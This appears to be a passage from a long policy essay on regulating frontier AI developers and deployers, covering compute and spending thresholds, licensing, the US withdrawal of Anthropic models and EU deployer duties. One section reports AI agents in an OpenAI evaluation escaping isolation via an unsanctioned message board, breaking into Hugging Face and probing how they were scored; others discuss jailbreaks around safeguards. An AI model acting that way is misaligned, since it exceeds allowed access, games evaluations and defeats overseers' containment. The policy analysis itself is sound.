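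Kumar and Manning checked the method against data from 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside their intervals. They had also used data from those years to set the method's parameters, which makes the check weaker evidence. Their database of notable models leaves out many smaller ones, but they also count some models that will never be offered in Europe or the United States and so won't be subject to the laws there.

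In May 2025, Epoch AI separately projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80. The projection of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both rely on the same database, so their agreement is only modest support for either.

Actual counts lag behind releases. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 publicly disclosed models. The list is undated, but Kumar and Manning cite a count of 30 for April 2025, so it probably dates from soon after and is too early to test the forecast of 77 for the end of 2026. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of further models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months, which suggests that the forecast rise is under way.

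France and Germany had already pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the threshold on its own but had not committed to doing so by April 2026. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after.

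### Models and companies

These forecasts count models rather than regulated parties. If the same dozen companies trained all 165 models, the regulator would still have only a dozen companies to supervise. The totals also include old models that their developers have withdrawn.

Kumar and Manning's assumptions give a rough idea of how many companies could compete at the frontier. Their simulation allows the largest training run to take anywhere from 5% to 50% of the compute used in a year to train released models. At most two developers could do a run that size if the share is 50%, and at most twenty if it is 5%.

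The number of models also depends on how they are counted. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because the company made R1 by training V3 further, but they would count as two under a law that required a report on every released version. California's law requires a large developer to publish one safety framework for the company and a new report for each new or substantially changed model, so more models mean more paperwork even if the number of companies stays the same.

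### Objections to counting compute

The main objection is that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with its o1 model, which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. On a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. The writers think the extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used for GPT-4o's initial training, though o1 also spent longer on each answer. At that proportion, a developer could improve a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP this way and remain below the American threshold.

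*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, makes the problem worse because the usual method of counting compute includes only the small model's training. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the compute.

Even an honest developer may not know what to count as training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute from a failed run that the developer restarted, or compute another model used to write the training data. If a model keeps learning after release, its total keeps growing. Each state could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to choose whichever method kept them below the threshold.

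Dean Ball made an economic objection in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024). A rule based on a bank's size works against the bank's usual desire to grow, whereas developers already want to reduce compute because it is an expense. A fixed threshold would eventually cover much of the industry, while one that rose with the frontier would miss smaller companies that reached the same abilities a little later.

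Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) proposes using it as a first filter and basing any restrictions on tests of the model itself. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without a filter, every start-up would have to pay for those tests. If a full set of tests cost $1 million, testing the 324 models above 10²³ FLOP would have cost $324 million in 2025, while testing only the 30 or so above 10²⁵ FLOP would have cost about $30 million.

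The defence is convincing as long as new dangers appear first in the models that take the most compute. But in practice, officials can easily end up treating a filter as the whole rule. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the EU's presumption to matter more than its wording suggests, because it gives officials with few resources a definite cutoff.

### Regulating companies by what they spend

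Ball and Ramakrishnan would choose which companies to regulate based on their spending. Their sample definition covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

One argument for regulating companies rather than individual models is that many risks come from the way a company works. A spy could steal a training method that isn't specific to any one model, or an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. A company might also connect two models that are harmless separately, one very good at carrying out plans and the other knowledgeable about pathogens. A rule about individual models could miss all of these risks.

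Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify how large an adjustment makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any important new abilities it had found, and report major decisions in between.

They reject the more direct approach of regulating whoever has a dangerous model. The danger may emerge during training, when it is hardest to measure, and developers would have a reason not to look for it.

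#### Spending hidden across a group

A developer could try to stay below the threshold by dividing its research among several companies. Three subsidiaries that each spent $400 million would all be below it, even though the group spent $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this kind of evasion in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that an attempt would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

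The reply is good, but the statute should still deal with the problem directly. The sample definition refers to "an individual or entity" and doesn't mention corporate groups, whereas California adds together the revenue of all companies under common control. Defining AI research is likely to cause more trouble. The sample definition depends partly on whether the aim is a model with abilities comparable to a human's, and a company could dispute that for years.

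#### A small firm with a dangerous model

Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection more seriously. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, a spending threshold would miss most of the companies whose models posed that risk. They reply that the biggest developers would still pose special risks and need their own rules. For the other companies, they suggest separate rules if there are few enough of them, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They concede that they have no very good answer beyond that, and that restricting who may possess or use such models would threaten personal liberty.

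The proposal is a reasonable way to supervise large companies. It partly answers the California report's warning about company size because spending on AI, unlike total revenue, separates a developer from a manufacturer that is only experimenting with it. But it is a poor way to find every dangerous model, since it would miss another company like DeepSeek.

### Three developers compared

Three invented developers show how the definitions differ.

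- The *large laboratory* trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest run so far. It earns $10 billion a year and spends $8 billion on research.
- The *start-up* downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and refines it with another 10²³ FLOP, which costs about $170,000. It earns $5 million.
- The *cheap entrant* trains a model from scratch with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for about $10 million, and nearly matches the laboratory's. It spends $200 million a year on research.

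| Definition | Large laboratory | Start-up | Cheap entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU systemic risk (10²⁵ FLOP) | Covered | Probably not | Only if the Commission designates its model |
| California and New York (10²⁶ FLOP) | Covered, upper tier | Probably not | Not covered |
| More than $1 billion on AI research | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
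| High score on a test of dangerous abilities | Covered | Depends on the refined model | Covered |

The laboratory is covered whichever definition a government picks, so the choice matters mainly for the other two.

In Europe, a company that modifies somebody else's model can become responsible for it as a new model. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025) says the usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the start-up, a third would be 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it used about one sixty-seventh of that. But the test is only indicative, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that officials assess each case separately. A small modification that removed a model's safeguards could therefore still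 count.

American law is less clear about a start-up that fine-tunes a bigger model, one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. California counts the compute from the original training run, so the fine-tuned model passes the threshold. But a frontier developer must also be a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold, and the start-up hasn't. The better reading is therefore that it is exempt. The opposite reading would cover anyone who fine-tuned a large enough open-weight model, even for a few hundred dollars.

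New entrants are the hardest case, since every definition based on compute or spending misses them. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

Lowering the compute threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cover the entrant but also many harmless models. The EU's power to designate individual models is more precise, and it adds one regulated party instead of dozens. But the Commission has to learn what the model can do, often only after its release. If the entrant has published the parameters by then, regulating it will not recall the copies people already have.

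## Duties on frontier developers, from disclosure to licensing

After deciding which developers to regulate, a government must decide how much to require of them. The mildest duty is to publish a safety plan, and the most severe is to get permission before training a model. The table orders six duties by how much access they give outsiders to the company.

| Duty | What the developer gives up | Example |
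|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | A document it writes itself | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act |
| Report serious incidents | Bad news, by a deadline | The same two laws, the EU's AI Act |
| Submit to an outside audit | Internal records and some access to models | White House Accord (voluntary) |
| Accept evaluators inside the company | Daily contact with staff and unreleased models | Dario Amodei's proposals of November 2026 |
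| Get permission before release | Control of the launch date | US practice since June 2026, according to critics |
| Get permission before training | Control of its research plans | Amodei's proposals, in part |

### Safety plans and incident reports

California's SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to write a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Each developer chooses its own tests and limits. The state can fine a developer for breaking its framework, but not for writing an undemanding one.

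Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days of discovering them, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours. California's fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is about 53 minutes of revenue for the previous section's hypothetical laboratory, which takes in $10 billion a year. California's law therefore relies mostly on publicity and on protecting employees who report dangers.

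The EU's AI Act requires more. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which calls for independent evaluators in most cases. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a laboratory with a turnover of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million. Developers don't need permission to release a model in Europe, but the Commission can demand access to it and require them to withdraw it from the European market.

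### Auditors and resident evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary pledge on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on deadlines with the White House in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent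 board committee that reviews compliance.

Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet all of its own deadlines with an auditor who had not started work. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, and the standards are its own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The description is fair, though an auditor with a contract and a reputation to protect is still better than none.

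Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went considerably further in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing to make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory and to put evaluators inside the laboratories. An evaluator on site can ask a researcher why a test stopped halfway, whereas an auditor mostly sees what the company has prepared. The law would need to restrict where evaluators can work afterwards to keep them from taking what they learn to a rival.

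### Harms that arise before release

Most rules about AI products start to apply when a company offers the product to somebody, but an accident in July 2026 involved no product. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

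A duty on deployers could not have prevented this, because there was no deployer, and neither could a duty on end users. A rule requiring permission before release would also have come too late, because a developer has to test a model's hacking abilities before it can apply for permission. The duties that do cover such a case govern how the developer isolates its tests, who monitors them, and whom it must tell when something escapes.

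SB 53 covers some of this. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. But the law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in apparently caused neither. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, but lawyers could dispute whether the message board qualifies.

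Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, drew a similar lesson at a panel on recent failures to contain AI agents. He said voluntary reports from companies had proved insufficient, and called for mandatory reports, powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how companies use models internally. Existing law does offer a remedy after harm occurs, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit can compensate Hugging Face for a break-in, but it would be little use after an accident that killed thousands.

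### How the US government withdrew two models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that directed agencies to set up a "voluntary framework" (Arnold & Porter, 2026). A developer could ask the government whether a model under development counted as a "covered frontier model", give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and help choose those partners. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The legal journal Just Security notes that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without statutory authority.

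A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model. According to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Fable 5's main safeguard is to have an older, weaker model answer questions that touch on risky subjects such as hacking or biology.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

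The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter. David Sacks, a former White House official for AI, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon. He also said Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a workaround. Without the test report, outsiders can't tell who is right.

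#### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Its Bureau of Industry and Security had previously used such letters to stop sales of chips to China, but Rozenshtein writes that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

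It is doubtful that a chatbot's answer is an export at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* goes through the argument. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the model's parameters or code. The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can distil a model by asking it enough questions, so access amounts to a slow release. But people can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the regulations do not treat handing over the program as this kind of export.

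The letter was also weak because it cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries but covered foreigners of every nationality. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that the legal basis was novel and uncertain, which seems right. It would be odd to treat renting out a model as an export when even the remote access rule of November 2026 does not treat renting out a chip as one.

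A legal technology company sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Under the terms reported by Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

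The order bound one company, but it interrupted a service that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If having Fable instead of the next best model was worth five cents a day to 200 million of them, they would have lost $190 million over 19 days. A count of regulated parties or compliance costs would not include that loss.

### Licensing without a licensing law

On 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had requested this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a general release. In August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but did not publish it.

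Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the outcome a "de facto" licensing system in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), and argues the point most fully in his think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing. But the government now decides, as a licensing authority would, which standards a powerful model must meet, who may have it early and when the public may have it. A developer that has watched the government shut down a competitor's best product will treat a request as an order. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June.

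The argument is persuasive about that summer. Strictly, a licensing rule forbids an activity until an authority permits it, and no American law forbade OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone. But if OpenAI had refused the request, it would have risked losing the model altogether. The evidence is weaker for later models, because Conner noted in October that the public still did not know which models the framework covered. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether every frontier release now waits for approval.

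Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the arrangement the worst version of a licensing regime because it is arbitrary and acts after the fact. A company applying for an ordinary licence at least knows what it must prove and gets its answer before it signs up customers.

Anthropic has proposed a bill much weaker than a licensing requirement. Politico published the confidential draft in October 2026, and The Next Web described its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

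Licensing laws and Anthropic's draft differ in an important way when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. Under a licensing law, the developer has to wait until officials are satisfied. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to persuade a judge that the risk is imminent. An uncertain risk is unlikely to meet that test, so the model would go on sale.

Amodei's essays go further than his company's bill. In June he called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties for four kinds of risk. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* lists these as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted the government to have the power to block models that failed. In November he also proposed a power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much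 stronger model could help build its successor. He still opposed a general pause.

### The case for permission in advance

The standard argument for licensing comes from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They identify three features of the most capable models that make penalties after the fact a poor remedy:

- Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, so a developer may not know what it has made until late in training or after release.
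- Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, because users keep finding ways around them.
- Abilities spread. Others can steal a model, copy its methods or download its parameters if the developer publishes them.

Anderljung and colleagues would start with safety standards, registration, reports to the government, and a regulator that can punish developers who break the standards. Requiring a licence to release a model would go further, and requiring one to train a model would go further still. They say licensing could burden developers excessively if applied to the models of 2023, but may be justified once models threaten public safety on a large scale.

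The central question is how well that condition holds in 2026. The June order at least shows that the US government believes some models are dangerous enough to withdraw. If the government is right, there is a strong case for requiring developers to get permission before release, because withdrawing a model does not undo the attacks users have already carried out with it. The case is even stronger for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

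Requiring permission before training would address the problem of the Hugging Face break-in, because the requirement applies before there is a model to escape. But officials would have to decide without being able to examine the model's abilities, which are the main concern. They could examine the developer's security, testing plans and planned amount of compute, much as a nuclear regulator examines a reactor's design before construction.

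### Deciding what is safe enough

A licensing authority needs a standard, and Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* why one is hard to write. They study *approval regulation*, in which a company must run experiments and the government grants or refuses a licence partly on the results. Drug approval, the best-known example, relies on a stable product and on trials that measure known kinds of benefit and harm. But developers revise AI models constantly, and the same model may tutor a child and write software for a bank. Many of the feared harms have never happened, so there is no record for estimating their probability. These harms may also affect people who never used the model, and several companies may have contributed to them.

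A clean test result can prove little about rare failures. If a model passes *n* random tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million requests therefore takes about 3 million requests without a failure. A model that failed once in a million requests would still fail 1,000 times a day if it received a billion requests daily. Random tests also don't account for attackers, who look for a request that works and then use it repeatedly.

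The dispute over Fable was largely about how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which work very broadly. It says that testers spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak, and it suspects that no company can prevent every narrow one. It argues that if a single narrow jailbreak were grounds for withdrawal, no developer could release a new frontier model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but a rule against any known jailbreak probably would exclude every model on the market. A rule against only universal jailbreaks, however, would allow a model with a disastrous narrow one.

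Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, and they expect regulators to learn from milder rules and better tests. This suggests starting with the milder rules higher up the table and moving down as the measurements improve. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) propose a regulator for the most advanced AI development in Britain that would work from flexible principles. Such a regulator can respond to dangers legislators did not foresee, but it also has more discretion, which companies find harder to plan for and easier to distrust.

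### Barriers to entry

AEI, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, warns that government licensing tends to become a "competitive moat" that protects established companies from newcomers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation provides some evidence of the harm digital rules can do. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that the regulation drove about a third of the apps on Google's store out of the market and that the arrival of new apps fell by half.

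However, that law applies to small companies as well as large ones. The revenue test in SB 53 and the RAISE Act spares start-ups nearly all of the burden. Even at the frontier, testing is cheap compared with training. A $1 million set of tests would add about 0.6% to the $174 million cost calculated earlier for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

Waiting for a licence is a bigger obstacle than paying for one. If a licence took 90 days, the large laboratory would earn about $2.5 billion during the wait from models it already sells. The cheap entrant, which spends $200 million a year on research, would spend $49 million and might have nothing else to sell. A legislature could reduce this disadvantage by setting a firm deadline, after which an application is approved if the regulator has not responded, or by requiring licences only for models more capable than any already on the market. The second rule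 would let an entrant catch up without permission, but it would also let a second company release a dangerous model because the first had already done so.

### Capture of the regulator

A regulator is *captured* when it comes to serve the interests of the companies it supervises. This is more likely when there are few of them. A dozen developers employ most of the people who understand frontier models, so an agency has to hire from them, and its staff may hope to return. An overworked agency also has a reason to prefer an industry with few companies, because they are easier to supervise than many.

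According to Axios, Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic's leaked bill is some evidence for the charge, since the company was circulating a draft of a law that would govern it. But companies' support for regulation is weak evidence either way. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, which they might have done because they were frightened or because a slowdown that binds everyone protects their lead. A better test is whether each clause would burden or relieve the companies. Resident evaluators would mostly burden the leading laboratories, while a clause that overrides stricter state laws would relieve them.

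In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers, rather than rely on a central regulator. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. If one certifier grew slow or incompetent, developers could move to another.

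Developers could also switch to a more lenient certifier. Ball's plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they depend on the government watching certifiers closely and being willing to dismiss one, which restores much of the need for public expertise. Victims would also bear some of the losses under the plan, because they could no longer sue a certified developer when a customer misused its model.

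### Leverage over disfavoured companies

A company that needs permission to sell its main product has a strong reason to please whoever grants it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that vetting before release would let an administration extract concessions from developers, which might start with safety and extend to what a model may say. Center for American Progress says that with secret rules, the White House could name one political party a "trusted partner" with early access to the newest models and leave out the other.

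The treatment of Anthropic gives these fears some support. The company had been disputing military uses of its models with the Pentagon for months, and the administration was fighting in court to designate it a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Amazon, reportedly the source of the complaint, invests in Anthropic, supplies it and competes with it.

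The government lifted the order in less than three weeks, which it probably would not have done if it had wanted to destroy Anthropic. Two weeks after issuing the order, it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Even the Center for American Progress allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The government could also have had bad motives and still been responding to a real danger. The episode does undermine the objection that a licensing statute would hand politicians a weapon, because export law had already given them one, with fewer restrictions than a statute would probably impose.

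Foreign customers have less protection than American ones, partly because they cannot vote in American elections. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. A hospital in Lyon may reasonably prefer a slightly worse model that no foreign government can turn off.

Several proposals would limit the government's discretion. Tech Policy Press suggests publishing the level of ability or compute that triggers a review while keeping the detailed tests secret, as export rules already do with chip performance. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of model weights should carry the protections American law gives to speech, whether or not the weights are speech. The Center for American Progress wants restrictions to be temporary, with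 mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a power for Congress to overrule the president.

An expiry date would be the simplest of these to enforce. If an emergency order lapsed after 14 days unless a judge extended it, the government could still act within hours. Under that rule, it would have had to defend the June order in court by 26 June, four days before it gave the models back.

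## Rules for companies that build on and deploy models

Officials who approve a model can test how it answers questions, but not every task that its buyers will use it for. Suppose a developer sells access to a language model, a software company builds a recruitment tool on it, and a hotel chain uses the tool to rank job applicants. The developer may never learn that the hotel chain is using its model. The software company knows that its tool ranks people, but only the hotel chain knows which jobs it is filling, who has applied and what the consequences of a mistake would be.

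If a hotel chain's hiring tool recommends an unsuitable cook, the chain wastes an hour on an interview, but if it rejects a good one, she loses a chance of a job and nobody at the hotel finds out. Recommending an unsuitable night manager is a much more serious mistake, because that person would have keys to every room. A developer therefore can't choose one acceptable error rate for both jobs.

Fairness also depends on the setting. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. Suppose 100 people under 40 and 100 people over 40 apply for a job that requires a certificate, which 50 of the younger applicants and 25 of the older ones hold. A tool that selects exactly the certificate holders makes no errors, but it selects younger people twice as often. To equalise the two rates, it would have to reject people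 who have the certificate or accept people who don't. The hotel chain could instead reconsider whether the job needs the certificate, which neither the developer nor the software company can decide.

Deployers use a model in a specific setting, so a regulator can set a limit on errors or bias and check actual results against it, even if the deployer can't fix the model.

### An employer's duties under the EU AI Act

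The EU's AI Act bans nine practices outright. Among the uses it allows, it sets the strictest rules for those it calls high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. In the Act's terms, the software company is the "provider" of the recruitment tool and the hotel chain is its deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* page has the text of the deployer's duties, which for the hotel chain would work as follows:

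1. It uses the tool according to the provider's instructions. If they say the tool handles only applications in English, the chain can't give it Italian ones.
2. It appoints people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the tool.
3. It makes sure that any data it feeds in is relevant and representative enough for the purpose.
4. It tells applicants that it is using the tool to help decide about them. Before using the tool on existing staff, for promotions say, it must also inform them and their representatives.
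5. It monitors the tool and keeps the automatic logs for at least six months.
6. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it stops using it and informs the provider and the authorities. It must report a serious incident immediately.

A public employer, such as a city hospital, must also register its use of the system, and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* notes that public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no deployer duties.

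Human oversight is probably the hardest of these duties to enforce. If the tool rejects 2,000 applicants a year and a recruiter spends three minutes on each, the reviews take 100 hours. At ten seconds each they take under six hours, but the recruiter is then approving whatever the tool suggests. Article 26 requires the overseer to have "the necessary support" but doesn't specify how much time that means. A regulator could check how often overseers overrule the tool, though a low rate might mean either that the tool works well or that reviewers aren't checking carefully.

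#### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 but have been delayed. Rules for recruitment and the other listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, and rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

The main reason was a lack of technical standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write them, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also cites delays in setting up national authorities and a heavier compliance burden than expected.

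The lack of standards is a better excuse for delaying the rules for software companies than for employers. A software company can't easily prove that its tool meets a standard that hasn't been written, but a hotel chain can already tell applicants that software is ranking them. Legislators could have kept the original date for the duty to inform applicants. For now, applicants have to rely on data protection and equality law, and on a few parts of the Act that already apply, such as the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces.

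The amending law also loosened a duty on deployers, who previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough and now need only take measures to help them learn. It also lets deployers process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. This fixes a problem for employers, who can't tell whether a tool rejects disabled applicants more often without knowing who is disabled.

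### What compliance costs

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs per system for "certain" high-risk systems. The figure is second-hand, and a company that only uses a system will probably pay much less than the one that builds it. A software company that spent €40,400 and had 1,000 customers could recover it by charging each one about €40 more.

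An employer can't share its costs in this way. At €30 an hour, 100 hours of reviewing rejected applications would cost the hotel chain €3,000 a year, and every other employer with the same tool would need its own reviewer.

An official count of the employers affected would be hard to produce, because a business becomes a deployer just by using a tool and only public bodies have to register as users. Without a count, nobody can say whether total spending would be closer to €300 million a year (100,000 employers spending €3,000 each) or €3 billion (a million employers spending the same).

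### Colorado's law and the existing regulators

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the best-known American attempt to regulate the use of AI in decisions about hiring, lending, housing and other important matters. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact.

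Colorado's 2024 text was more useful to a rejected applicant than Article 26 in one respect, because it required the employer to give her the main reasons, let her correct wrong data and, where feasible, let her appeal to a human. It exempted employers with fewer than 50 staff from much of the paperwork if they didn't train the system on their own data. Like the EU, Colorado postponed its rules before employers had to follow them, moving the starting date from February to June 2026. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, while Illinois enacted a narrower law on discriminatory AI in hiring.

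A government can also regulate deployers without any AI law. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission already enforces job discrimination law, and the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that such agencies can use their existing staff, tests and powers. A California law helps by stopping defendants from avoiding liability on the ground that an AI system acted autonomously.

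The drawback is that one product can fall under several agencies or none. A health chatbot that also answers insurance questions might face conflicting rules. Britain relies heavily on existing regulators. In Brown's example of a tool that checks lung X-rays, the medicines regulator assesses the tool's safety, the data protection and equality regulators can ask for its documentation, and a fourth body inspects the hospital that uses it.

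Existing rules may also assume that a person made the decision. A 2026 review for Britain's financial regulator, quoted by Reed and colleagues, warned that autonomous AI could make it hard to identify anyone responsible for a decision.

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that even a small country can enforce rules on deployers, because it can penalise a local business without help from abroad. They also expect honest companies to want action against competitors who ignore the law. But no agency could inspect every employer, so much of the enforcement would have to start with complaints. A job applicant can complain about a tool only if she knows the employer used one, so enforcement also depends on the duty to inform her.

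### How a weak rule on deployers can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use a mathematical model to show that a rule for downstream companies alone can make a product less safe than no rule would. Their model has a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it, like the software company with the recruitment tool. Events happen in this order:

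1. The government announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer builds a model with safety level *x*.
4. The specialist keeps that level or raises it to *y*.
5. Customers pay for the finished product, and pay more if it is safer.

Either company can refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing.

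For a worked case, assume that the revenue equals *y*, that the companies split it equally, and that each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Then

developer's profit = *y*/2 − *x*²

specialist's profit = *y*/2 − (*y* − *x*)².

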